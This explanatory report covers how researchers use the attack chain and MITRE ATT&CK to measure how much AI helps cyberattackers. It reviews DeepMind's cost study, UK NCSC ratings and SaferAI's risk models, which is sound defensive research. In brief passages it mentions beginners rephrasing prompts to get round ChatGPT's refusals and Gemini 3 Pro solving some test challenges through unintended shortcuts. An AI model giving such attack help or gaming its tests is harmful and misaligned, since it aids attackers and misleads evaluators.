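# Using ATT&CK and attack-chain frameworks to assess how much AI helps cyber attackers

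## Attack stages, ATT&CK and the meaning of uplift

The attack chain and MITRE ATT&CK are two schemes that security analysts use to divide a cyberattack into parts. The attack chain, which many analysts call the kill chain, is Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of an intrusion. Lockheed Martin is an American defence company. ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacker behaviour seen in real incidents, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Defenders use both to reconstruct what an intruder did and to find the points where they could have stopped the attack.

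In recent years researchers have also used these schemes to study where in an attack artificial intelligence gives the attacker real help. In 2025, Google DeepMind examined which stages require the most resources from attackers, and the non-profit SaferAI modelled how AI changes the chance that an attack succeeds. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic mapped the behaviour of accounts it had banned for malicious use of its models. Comparing their results requires care about how each scheme divides up an attack and what counts as help.

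### The attack chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin wrote *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011) for organisations facing well-funded groups that came back year after year to steal sensitive information. They adapted an idea from American military targeting doctrine, where planners call the process a "chain" because a failure at any step interrupts it.

Their chain starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker researches and selects a target. In weaponization, the attacker prepares the attack, typically by hiding a remote-access program inside an ordinary-looking file. Delivery brings that file to the target. In exploitation, the attacker's code runs, either because it abuses a software flaw or because a user is tricked into running it. Installation gives the attacker lasting access, and command and control opens a channel for directing the compromised machine from outside.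 Attackers carry out their goal only in the last stage, actions on objectives. Hutchins and his co-authors found that this goal was most often to copy data out.

Because each stage depends on the one before, a defender needs to block only one of them to stop the attack. Hutchins and colleagues describe an intruder who uses a new exploit that no security product recognises, but wastes it by reusing tools or infrastructure that defenders have already learned to block. For the same reason, AI gives only limited help to an attacker who improves at one stage but stays weak at the next.

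The chain is also lopsided. Its first six stages cover getting in and keeping a foothold, while the last covers everything afterwards, including lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network).

### Tactics and techniques

ATT&CK covers what happens inside the network in much more detail. MITRE's staff began it in 2013 to improve the detection of intruders who had already broken in, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018). Its basic units are tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, such as gaining initial access or stealing login details. A technique is a specific way of reaching that goal, with its own number in the catalogue. Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. One technique can serve several tactics, since the same method may help an intruder both to stay in a system and to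 gain higher privileges there.

The first public version of ATT&CK, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026), the current version for enterprise networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and its recorded campaigns now include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Most of the research on AI uses an older list of 14 tactics, from before MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment in April 2026 (MITRE's *Updates*, April 2026).

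MITRE's analysts draw mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, so a behaviour usually enters ATT&CK after somebody has caught an attacker doing it. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Some techniques, such as logging in with a valid account, are things employees do every day, so an alarm on each instance would be useless.

The difference that matters most for judging AI is one of order. The attack chain is a sequence. ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order and, as MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, may not all occur in a single intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. A simple data theft looks like this in the two schemes:

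| What happens | Attack-chain stage | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies a company and picks an employee to deceive | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| The attacker prepares a malicious document | Weaponization | Resource development |
| The document reaches the employee by email | Delivery | Initial access |
| The employee opens it and the attacker's code runs | Exploitation | Execution |
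| The code sets up lasting access | Installation | Persistence |
| The infected computer contacts the attacker's server | Command and control | Command and control |
| The attacker explores the network, steals a password and reaches a file server | Actions on objectives | Discovery, credential access, lateral movement |
| The attacker gathers the files and copies them out | Actions on objectives | Collection, exfiltration |

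Suppose the thief buys a stolen password and logs in. There is no malicious document and perhaps no installed program, so several stages of the chain are empty. In ATT&CK, the analyst leaves out the tactics that did not occur. Or suppose the first file server holds nothing of value, so the thief explores again, steals another password and moves again, perhaps five times. An analyst can record each of those techniques in ATT&CK, but a plain list of them does not show that the sequence was repeated, or who or what decided to repeat it. This omission matters more when software, rather than a person, links the steps.

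### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Measuring it requires a baseline, which is the estimated cost, success rate or harm of attacks made without useful AI. The baseline should account for the search engines, criminal marketplaces and decades of hacking tools that attackers already have. *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank (Hamin and Scott, 2024), gives an example from reconnaissance. Automated scanners that probe a network for weak points are already easy to get, so an experienced hacker would gain little even if a language model could write a good new one. A beginner who had never heard of such tools might gain more from being told about them.

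Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, the DeepMind study, separate two kinds of uplift. Capability uplift lets an attacker carry out attacks formerly beyond their skill. Throughput uplift lets an attacker run more attacks, or run them faster. (They list new risks from autonomous systems separately.)

A hypothetical example shows the difference between throughput uplift and capability uplift. A criminal gets into one company in ten and, once inside, reaches the valuable files one time in a hundred, so a thousand attempts yield one theft on average. If AI lets the criminal make ten thousand attempts in the same time, thefts rise to ten with no increase in skill, which is throughput uplift. If AI instead raises the chance of reaching the files to one in ten, a thousand attempts also yield ten thefts, but this is capability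 uplift because the criminal now regularly beats defences that used to hold. The damage is the same in both cases, but better filtering of mass attacks would help against the extra volume, and stronger internal barriers would help against the extra skill.

Test scores do not directly measure uplift. Many evaluations of AI models use capture-the-flag tests, hacking exercises in which success means finding a hidden string in a prepared system. These tests involve no attacker, with or without AI, so they provide no baseline. They also make some tasks easier than they would be in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, points out that evaluators tell the model exactly what to look for, and that published solutions may have been in its training data. Larger simulated networks are more realistic but often have no defenders. Test scores can also understate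 uplift, since a model that fails an exercise on its own may still be useful to a person who can correct its mistakes.

Tying the test to ATT&CK does not remove this difficulty. In 2025, MITRE's own researchers published OCCULT, a set of model tests that includes questions linked to ATT&CK techniques. The link makes it easier to see which attacker behaviours a model knows about, but it does not show how much further a real attacker would get with that knowledge.

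Records of actual misuse have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how much AI helped the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 real cases, but they describe these as "use attempts", and an attempt may fail or may save the attacker only ten minutes. Anthropic found that 832 banned accounts had, between them, used AI for all 14 ATT&CK tactics. This is good evidence of where attackers use AI, but it doesn't show what the same people could have done without it.

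The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others with ordinary resources. Hamin and Scott ran a very small one in June 2023. Four participants, three of whom had never written code, worked through online hacking games of rising difficulty, using either ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model) or Google Search at each level. ChatGPT helped the beginners produce working code and commands more quickly. It also gave them false answers that were hard for them to spot, and it refused some broad questions about hacking, though several participants got round the refusals by rephrasing. Four people are far too few to estimate uplift, and the model is now more than three years old. The design is still the right one because it uses a search engine as the baseline.

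### Why analysts divide attacks

The example of the invented criminal also shows why a single figure for "AI and hacking" would be misleading. If AI made entry to every company certain and changed nothing else, a thousand attempts would still yield only ten thefts, because ninety-nine in a hundred intruders would get stuck inside. Help at the stage where attackers usually fail is far more useful to them than help at a stage they already find easy, and an overall score hides this difference.

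Defenders also have a practical reason to look at individual attack stages. They have limited money and must choose between measures such as training staff to recognise deceptive emails, patching software faster and watching internal traffic more closely. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a company can't work out which defences to strengthen from an AI's high score on a reverse-engineering test. A finding that AI makes one stage of an attack much cheaper is more useful for that decision.

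AI companies assess their own models in a similar way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they often use the attack chain to trace how an attack would progress and ATT&CK to map the tactics and techniques within it. They can then look for bottlenecks, the stages that are costly or difficult for attackers, and test whether a model helps at those stages significantly more than other available resources do. Each company judges for itself what counts as significant. The companies' risk thresholds also focus on low-skilled attackers and mostly leave out the skilled, well-resourced groups that could do the most harm.

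### Two early judgements, stage by stage

In 2020, before ChatGPT, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology went through the attack chain and asked what AI might automate. The two best-known assessments since ChatGPT's release came out within weeks of each other in early 2024, and both gave separate ratings for attackers of different skill levels.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, made a forecast for the two years to come. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) used a scale running from minimal through moderate to plain "uplift" and then significant uplift:

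| Part of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
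| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected beginners to gain most from AI, and to do so in deceiving people. This gain was "from a low base", so a novice could improve a great deal and still be far less dangerous than a state. It expected AI to give novices no help in moving through a network once they were inside. The rating for exfiltration reflects AI's ability to summarise stolen data quickly and pick out what is valuable. The NCSC counted efficiency as part of "capability uplift", so its ratings mix greater skill with greater speed.

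In the table, the NCSC's analysts rated the gain in malware and exploits as moderate for less-skilled attackers, but in the accompanying text they wrote that any limited uplift in this area would very probably go only to actors who were already capable. The public version does not explain the ratings in enough detail to resolve this apparent contradiction.

Hamin and Scott condensed ATT&CK's 14 tactics into five phases and assessed the models available at the time, using published research and their own experiment. They agreed with the NCSC that AI helped both experts and beginners most with social engineering, but gave more specific reasons. In two studies, emails written by language models drew fewer clicks than emails written by people with experience or training in deception, so skilled attackers stood to gain mainly from faked voices and video. Beginners and attackers writing in a foreign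 language could gain from AI-written text.

They thought AI did not yet meaningfully help anyone find new software flaws, but they expected it to improve and rated the future risk as high. They were slightly less dismissive than the NCSC about AI's help with lateral movement. Their answer for unskilled attackers was "maybe", if the models became reliable enough.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) shifted the emphasis from deceiving people to exploiting software. It judged that the most significant development would very probably come from AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would shorten it further. The agency still expected only highly capable states to use AI to the full in advanced operations, and it thought fully automated, end-to-end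 advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

The 2024 verdict on finding flaws is out of date. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. CSIS analysts still think the more urgent problem is that AI speeds up existing methods of attack, which is throughput uplift.

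The low ratings for lateral movement are also outdated. In July, Defense One (2026) reported that research by the security firm Check Point had found attackers using AI in some form at every stage, including to move through victims' networks. In some attacks, AI systems carried out thousands of commands with less human direction than researchers had seen before, although a Check Point executive said this was not yet fully autonomous hacking.

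## Google DeepMind's study of which stages cost attackers most

Attackers use AI at every stage of an attack, but defenders also need to know where it helps most. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is a collapse in the time, skill or money needed for particular stages of the attack chain that most attackers previously could not manage.

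One of the study's examples is the search for a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker. Finding one can take specialists months, so such attacks are mostly limited to skilled and well-funded groups. If AI did most of the work, those groups could find more flaws with the same staff (throughput uplift), and weaker groups could start finding them too (capability uplift). AI would not bring these gains at a stage that already took little effort.

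### From a basket of attacks to a score

The method is based on how economists measure inflation. Statisticians choose a basket of goods that represents what households buy, then track its price. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a basket of typical cyberattacks whose cost researchers would re-estimate as AI improves. The work has four steps: choose the attacks, find the bottlenecks in each, write tests aimed at those bottlenecks, and combine the results into a "cost differential score".

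To choose the attacks, the researchers started from at least 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued from more than 20 countries. Some people were researching known software flaws or the staff of a target organisation. Others wanted more persuasive scam emails, or help finding sensitive documents in a large store of files. Google has not published the records of these attempts, so outsiders cannot check how the researchers used them to choose the attacks. The records are also limited to what Google can see. The researchers describe known hacking groups using Gemini, Google's own model, but someone who ran a downloaded model on a private machine would probably not appear.

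Google DeepMind studied how real attacks unfold using evidence from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates breaches, along with public incident reports and advice from outside experts. It then selected attack types by how common they are, how much harm they do, and how much AI seemed likely to help with them.

That last criterion weakens the comparison with inflation, because a statistics office does not choose goods for its basket on the expectation that their prices will fall. A basket of attacks chosen partly because they are sensitive to AI will tend to overstate how much AI lowers the cost of attacks in general.

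The authors count seven attack types, a list that SaferAI later reused and criticised, although their descriptions cover only six:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable by overloading it
- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses flaws in the way websites query their databases
- zero-day attacks

The final score would be an average across the basket, possibly weighted by how common or how serious each type of attack is. The score would depend heavily on the weights. Suppose AI cut the cost of phishing by 30% and the cost of zero-day attacks by 10%. If phishing got three times the weight because it is more common, the score would be 25%. If zero-day attacks got three times the weight because they do more damage, it would be 15%. Rodriguez and colleagues explain how to build such a score but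 do not report one for any model.

### Thirteen attacks, priced by experts

The researchers drew up a first list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's accounts of past breaches. They then checked it against thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards that caused exceptional harm or could have. These included the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian nuclear equipment, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, and data thefts from Target, Equifax and Marriott.

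Ten offensive security experts at Google each assessed two of the attacks. For every stage, they estimated what it would cost a typical expert at the company to repeat the attack without AI, giving ranges for days of work and for direct expenses such as hardware. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks and could revise their figures after seeing each other's reasoning. For each of the other six, one expert made the estimate and a second commented on it anonymously.

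The authors converted days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000, or roughly $2,000 per working day. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
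| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

The 10% threshold is fairly low. If an attack's costs were spread evenly across the seven stages, each would account for about 14%, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The thirteen attacks averaged between two and three bottlenecks each. Costs were spread more evenly in the big data breaches than in the other attacks.

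Suppose an attack costs $100,000, split between stages according to the average shares. Weaponization would cost about $36,000, so AI that halved that would save the attacker about $18,000, or 18% of the total. AI that made installation free would save only $3,200, or 3.2%, because installation is such a small part of the cost.

One attack distorts the table's averages, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, in which intruders reached many organisations through a tampered software update. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives, the last stage, falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its average share of an attack's cost falls from 17.6% to 11%. These averages imply that the experts estimated the cost of SolarWinds' last stage at about $6.6 million, or some 97% of the whole attack. Halving the cost of weaponization in such an attack would save less than 2% of the total.

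Weaponization is therefore the most expensive stage if every attack counts equally, but if every dollar counts equally, actions on objectives comes first, with about 63% of the spending to weaponization's 25% or so. Actions on objectives, the last stage of the chain, is so broad that the survey cannot separate the cost of lateral movement from that of finding files and copying them out.

Another problem with using these figures to find the hardest stages is that all thirteen attacks got far enough to become famous, and the experts estimated only the effort of repeating them. A stage that takes a Google expert two days looks easy in the survey, even if most attackers fail there or get caught. A beginner might buy a ready-made tool and skip most of the work of weaponization, then get stuck at a later stage that the expert would find routine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber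 Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers state such assumptions openly, including whether they have novices or well-resourced groups in mind.

Rodriguez and colleagues state that their estimates for all thirteen attacks assume the same typical expert, so that the attacks can be compared however skilled the original attackers were. They also asked for the minimum that a sophisticated attacker would need, to keep the original attackers' mistakes out of the estimates. This makes the survey a reasonable guide to where skilled attackers spend their time, but weaker evidence about who would gain new abilities from AI.

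### Fifty unpublished challenges

The researchers worked with outside organisations to write 50 new capture-the-flag challenges for the tests, so that the model could not have seen the solutions in training. Some challenges required the model to exploit a flaw in a single program or machine. Others required it to complete a task without alerting security software, or to work through several connected machines in a small simulated network.

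Only 32 of the 50 challenges are distinct, and the other 18 are variants of them. The set matches the survey only loosely. Eight of the distinct challenges cover exploitation, which accounted for about 10% of the average attack's cost, and four cover weaponization, which accounted for about 36%.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a Google model of the time. It had 30 interactions with the system to solve a challenge, each limited to one command, and it succeeded if the hidden string appeared anywhere in its commands or their output. It solved both of the trivial challenges included as a basic check, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. In total, it succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or about 16%.

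The results by skill look like this:

| Skill | Solved | Counts that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper reports only percentages. The counts in the last column fit those percentages if no challenge belongs to two groups, and they add up to 11 solved challenges out of 50. The results by difficulty add up to 12, so the paper's main result is slightly inconsistent. The groups are so small that one more or one fewer solved challenge could change how they compare. The apparent lead of reconnaissance over exploitation is based on a single solved challenge in each.

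Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or give significant help with a high-impact one. They thought AI was helping attackers work faster and at larger scale, but not enabling disruptive change. In a summary for a wider audience, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) also judged that the models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

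The low scores supported that judgement, but the study did not measure how much time or money AI would save attackers. The researchers had planned to compare how quickly and reliably someone could finish a task with and without AI, but in the tests they ran, the model worked alone. They reported solve rates and a heatmap of the attack stages.

Solve rates are hard to convert into savings for attackers. A model that succeeds one time in six may be very useful to an attacker who can retry with little effort and without being noticed, but worthless if the first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

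### Evasion and the cost argument

The study's most distinctive conclusion is that existing tests of AI concentrated on finding and exploiting software flaws, and neglected hiding from defenders and keeping long-term access. The researchers considered AI's potential in these neglected areas a substantial and underestimated threat, and the model they tested did score best in operational security.

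This conclusion fits poorly with the paper's own survey, in which the two stages it links to evasion, installation and command and control, cost attackers the least. Together they made up 9.6% of the average attack's cost, so even perfect AI help with both would save an attacker at most that much. The 40% score is also hard to interpret, because the operational security challenges may have been easier than the others.

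The best reply is that hiding well does more for an attacker than save working days, because an intruder whom defenders discover can lose everything spent up to that point. Some of the work of hiding also happens earlier, in weaponization, when the attacker builds malware that security software will not recognise. Both points are sound, but the first concerns the chance that an attack succeeds, which the experts did not estimate, and the second means that the costs of evasion are spread over stages in a way the survey does not show. The authors had good grounds for asking for more tests of evasion, but much less evidence that AI would help attackers most there.

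Flynn and colleagues' broader case for the method is more persuasive. They point out that the established frameworks were not designed for attackers who use AI. Costs by stage also give a company guidance on defences that a general hacking score does not. Researchers can update the basket and repeat the tests as attacks and models change.

In SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Framework to Exploit AI's Cyber Weaknesses*, Kevin Townsend treated the challenges that Gemini failed as good places for defenders to break the attack chain, because attackers would probably have no AI help there. Rodriguez and colleagues put more emphasis on the places where AI might soon remove an obstacle. A company could sensibly follow both pieces of advice, but Townsend's depends on the latest test results, which changed within months.

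### Google's later results

Google turned the challenges into its "key skills" benchmark and began using it in decisions about new models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reports that the Deep Think model solved six of the eight easy challenges, 17 of the 28 medium ones and four of the 12 hard ones. These results are only roughly comparable with those of the original study, because Google had made a few challenges more realistic and therefore harder, and it gave Deep Think up to 50 attempts at each, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

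The model card also relates the scores to the cost of an attack. Google's "critical capability level" is the point at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. At the time, Google set the level for help with cyberattacks at a tenfold reduction in the overall cost of a high-impact attack. It judged that Deep Think had not reached this level, although the model did meet a lower "alert threshold" that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to reach.

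A tenfold cost reduction is a very demanding standard. On the averages in the 2025 survey, an attacker who got weaponization and reconnaissance for free would still pay about 45% of the original cost. To pay less than a tenth, the attacker would need to get the five most expensive stages for free. A model that halved the cost of every stage would let criminals attack twice as often on the same budget, but it would still fall far short of a tenfold reduction.

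Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental solved none of the 12 original hard challenges in the study published in spring 2025. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of them, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts examined the records and thought it could probably have solved them properly.

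Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges. Each simulates a full attack with several stages that the model must complete in order, and together they cover all seven attack types. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. It could do most of the separate tasks at a professional level but could not join them into an attack. This also exposes a gap in the cost argument, because adding up the savings at each stage assumes that a person or software can connect the stages. A skilled attacker can do that while using AI for the parts, so this result was more reassuring about beginners and autonomous systems than about experts.

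By then, Google had also changed its definition of the critical level. It had replaced the tenfold reduction with a test of whether the model gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new test is harder for outsiders to check, but it is closer to what matters, because a small saving on a very destructive attack could do more harm than a large saving on a minor one.

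Google still considered cost in its decision. One or two experts reviewed each of more than ten major attacks and estimated the cost of every stage, and Google estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. Google published the challenge scores but not these estimates, which would show where AI saves attackers the most. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with the hard ones. Google concluded that the model met the alert threshold but not the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's document for the next version, records the same conclusion.

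Google has kept the same general approach for its current models. The cybersecurity chapter of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again combines threat models, an assessment against the critical level and external testing. Gemini 3 Pro's failure on all 13 full attacks is now a year old and a poor guide to what current models can do. Rodriguez and colleagues gave finding zero-days as an example of work whose cost might collapse, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos can already do it on its own.

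## SaferAI's models of how AI changes the chance of a successful attack

DeepMind's experts estimated the cost of repeating attacks that had already worked, so their figures give little idea of how often attackers fail. Researchers at SaferAI and their co-authors addressed that question in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely an attacker is to complete each step of an attack, and how much AI changes that likelihood. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood can reveal bottlenecks as well as cost can, and may suit more kinds of risk.

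### Nine attacks from start to finish

Murray and colleagues started from DeepMind's seven attack types but objected that these do not describe full attacks. Phishing, for example, is only one step, and the harm depends on what the attacker does next. The team combined types of attacker, target and method into nine scenarios, with help from four cybersecurity experts. The attackers range from an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend to the top hacking unit of a leading state.

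| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated harm with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then redirecting invoice payments | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Clinics, law firms and others with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium companies | Phishing to steal logins for resale | Higher |
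| Gang of about ten | Banks, online businesses | Denial of service | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Small and medium companies | Ransomware | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state hackers | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state hackers | Major electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top state unit | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage | Lower |

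The rise in seven of the nine scenarios, shown in the last column, is less striking because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give more than negligible help. This selection has the same bias as DeepMind's basket. They also dropped attacks that were out of the attacker's reach, such as amateurs going after critical infrastructure. That is reasonable for a picture of present harm, but it removes the cases where capability uplift would be largest. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with such cases. The method multiplies a baseline, which is zero if nobody carries out the attack today.

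### From attackers to annual harm

Each scenario uses the same formula:

**expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

SaferAI published one baseline in full, for ransomware against small and medium companies. It assumed 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in harm a year.

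There are only 10 gangs because the scenario is narrow. SaferAI started with an assumed 700 ransomware crews of all sizes and counted those that have about ten members, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through a software flaw. It thought the true number of gangs could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts anywhere from 75 to 500, so the baseline is very uncertain even before AI is considered. As a check, SaferAI scaled up the gangs' income to cover all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, not far from one published estimate of $813 million in ransom payments for 2024. This suggests the baseline is roughly the right size, although the check relies on a guess that about 3,000 people do this work.

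The formula also helps separate kinds of uplift. More attempts per attacker is throughput uplift, and a higher probability of success is mostly capability uplift. The number of attackers is harder to classify. Murray and colleagues count it as part of attack volume, but AI clearly gives capability uplift to a newcomer who could not have managed the attack without it.

### How the steps multiply

To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI went through the 14 ATT&CK tactics and kept those whose failure would make the whole attack fail. It then estimated the chance that each remaining tactic would succeed, given that the previous step had worked. The figure for lateral movement, for example, applies only to gangs that have already got that far. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

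The amount an attacker can gain at any step is limited by how often that step already fails. For example, a hypothetical attack that needs four tactics, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, has an overall chance of 7.2%, the product of the four. If AI doubles the 0.2 to 0.4, the overall chance doubles to 14.4%. If AI instead raises the 0.9 to 1, the overall chance rises only to 8%, a gain of about 11%.

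It is harder to attribute the increase in the chance of success to individual steps when AI improves several at once. Suppose it raises the 0.2 to 0.4 and the 0.5 to 0.75. The first change alone would add 7.2 percentage points, and the second alone would add 3.6. Together they add 14.4, so 3.6 points come from the combination and can't be attributed to either change alone.

Murray and colleagues solve this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. They apply the method to logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. Each step's credit is the logarithm of the factor by which it improved. In the example, the steps improved by factors of 2 and 1.5, whose natural logarithms are about 0.69 and 0.41, so the first step gets 63% of the credit and the second gets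 37%.

These percentages are shares of a change and do not measure its size. A tactic that accounts for 60% of the change in one scenario may have improved less than a tactic that accounts for 20% in another.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

No data directly link an AI's test scores to the success of real attacks, so SaferAI relied on expert judgement. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked only on the scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium companies. They imagined a gang using an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty, then estimated each factor in the formula for that gang. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their estimates online and estimated again.

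This took too much expert time to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew many thousands of combinations from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible annual harm.

The test problems came from Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI chose its hardest setting, in which the AI has to find the flaw. The best scores SaferAI used were 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from an OpenAI coding agent.

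SaferAI used a questionable method to turn the BountyBench score into a level of ability. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI used a language model to help rank its 47 problems from easiest to hardest. OpenAI's agent had solved five of them, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. SaferAI added up these ranks and treated the result as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest problems. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder problems. The estimates for late 2025 therefore describe a hypothetical AI that is more reliable on easy problems than the real agent and worse on hard ones.

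Those scores are also more than a year old, and models have since become far stronger. Claude Mythos, which can find unknown flaws on its own, is well beyond the late-2025 setting. It is probably closer to SaferAI's second, hypothetical setting, an AI that can solve every task in both tests. SaferAI estimated that such an AI would raise the risk significantly further.

More fundamentally, neither test covers social engineering. The amateur phishing scenario showed the largest uplift, yet the estimators had to infer it from scores on hacking puzzles. Even in the ransomware scenario, SaferAI used Cybench to estimate AI's effect on ransom negotiations, and many of the human experts felt they could not generalise that far.

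### Which tactics gained most

No single factor in the formula accounted for most of the extra harm across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Uplift also did not clearly rise or fall with the attacker's skill.

SaferAI modeled pairs of small and large targets to see whether AI would help attackers move up to larger ones. The ransomware models showed no clear sign of this. In the sabotage models, more attackers targeted large electricity companies, but successful attacks on them increased less than those on small ones.

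Among the tactics, Murray and colleagues name three in their summary as gaining most from AI: execution (getting malicious code to run), impact (disrupting or damaging systems, for example by encrypting files) and initial access. Their detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation, which means gaining higher access rights. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely values were:

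| Tactic | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The most plausible result is the rise in the chance of gaining initial access, since BountyBench tests the skill of finding flaws in software. Human experts also expected this rise, with little help from weaker AI and then a jump with stronger AI. They disagreed widely about lateral movement. Some thought that an AI capable of hours of trial and error would help weaker gangs considerably, while others expected that activity to set off alarms. The simulated experts mostly agreed that barriers inside the network mattered more than the attacker's skill.

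However, these five tactics may stand out mainly because SaferAI looked for uplift there. To save time, it did not ask for new estimates for any step that already worked at least 85% of the time. In the ransomware scenario, this excluded discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. SaferAI also fixed reconnaissance and resource development at 100% and left out three other tactics, so only the five in the table remained. The omitted gains could be substantial. If AI made the four excluded steps certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise by 71%, more than if it made lateral movement certain to succeed.

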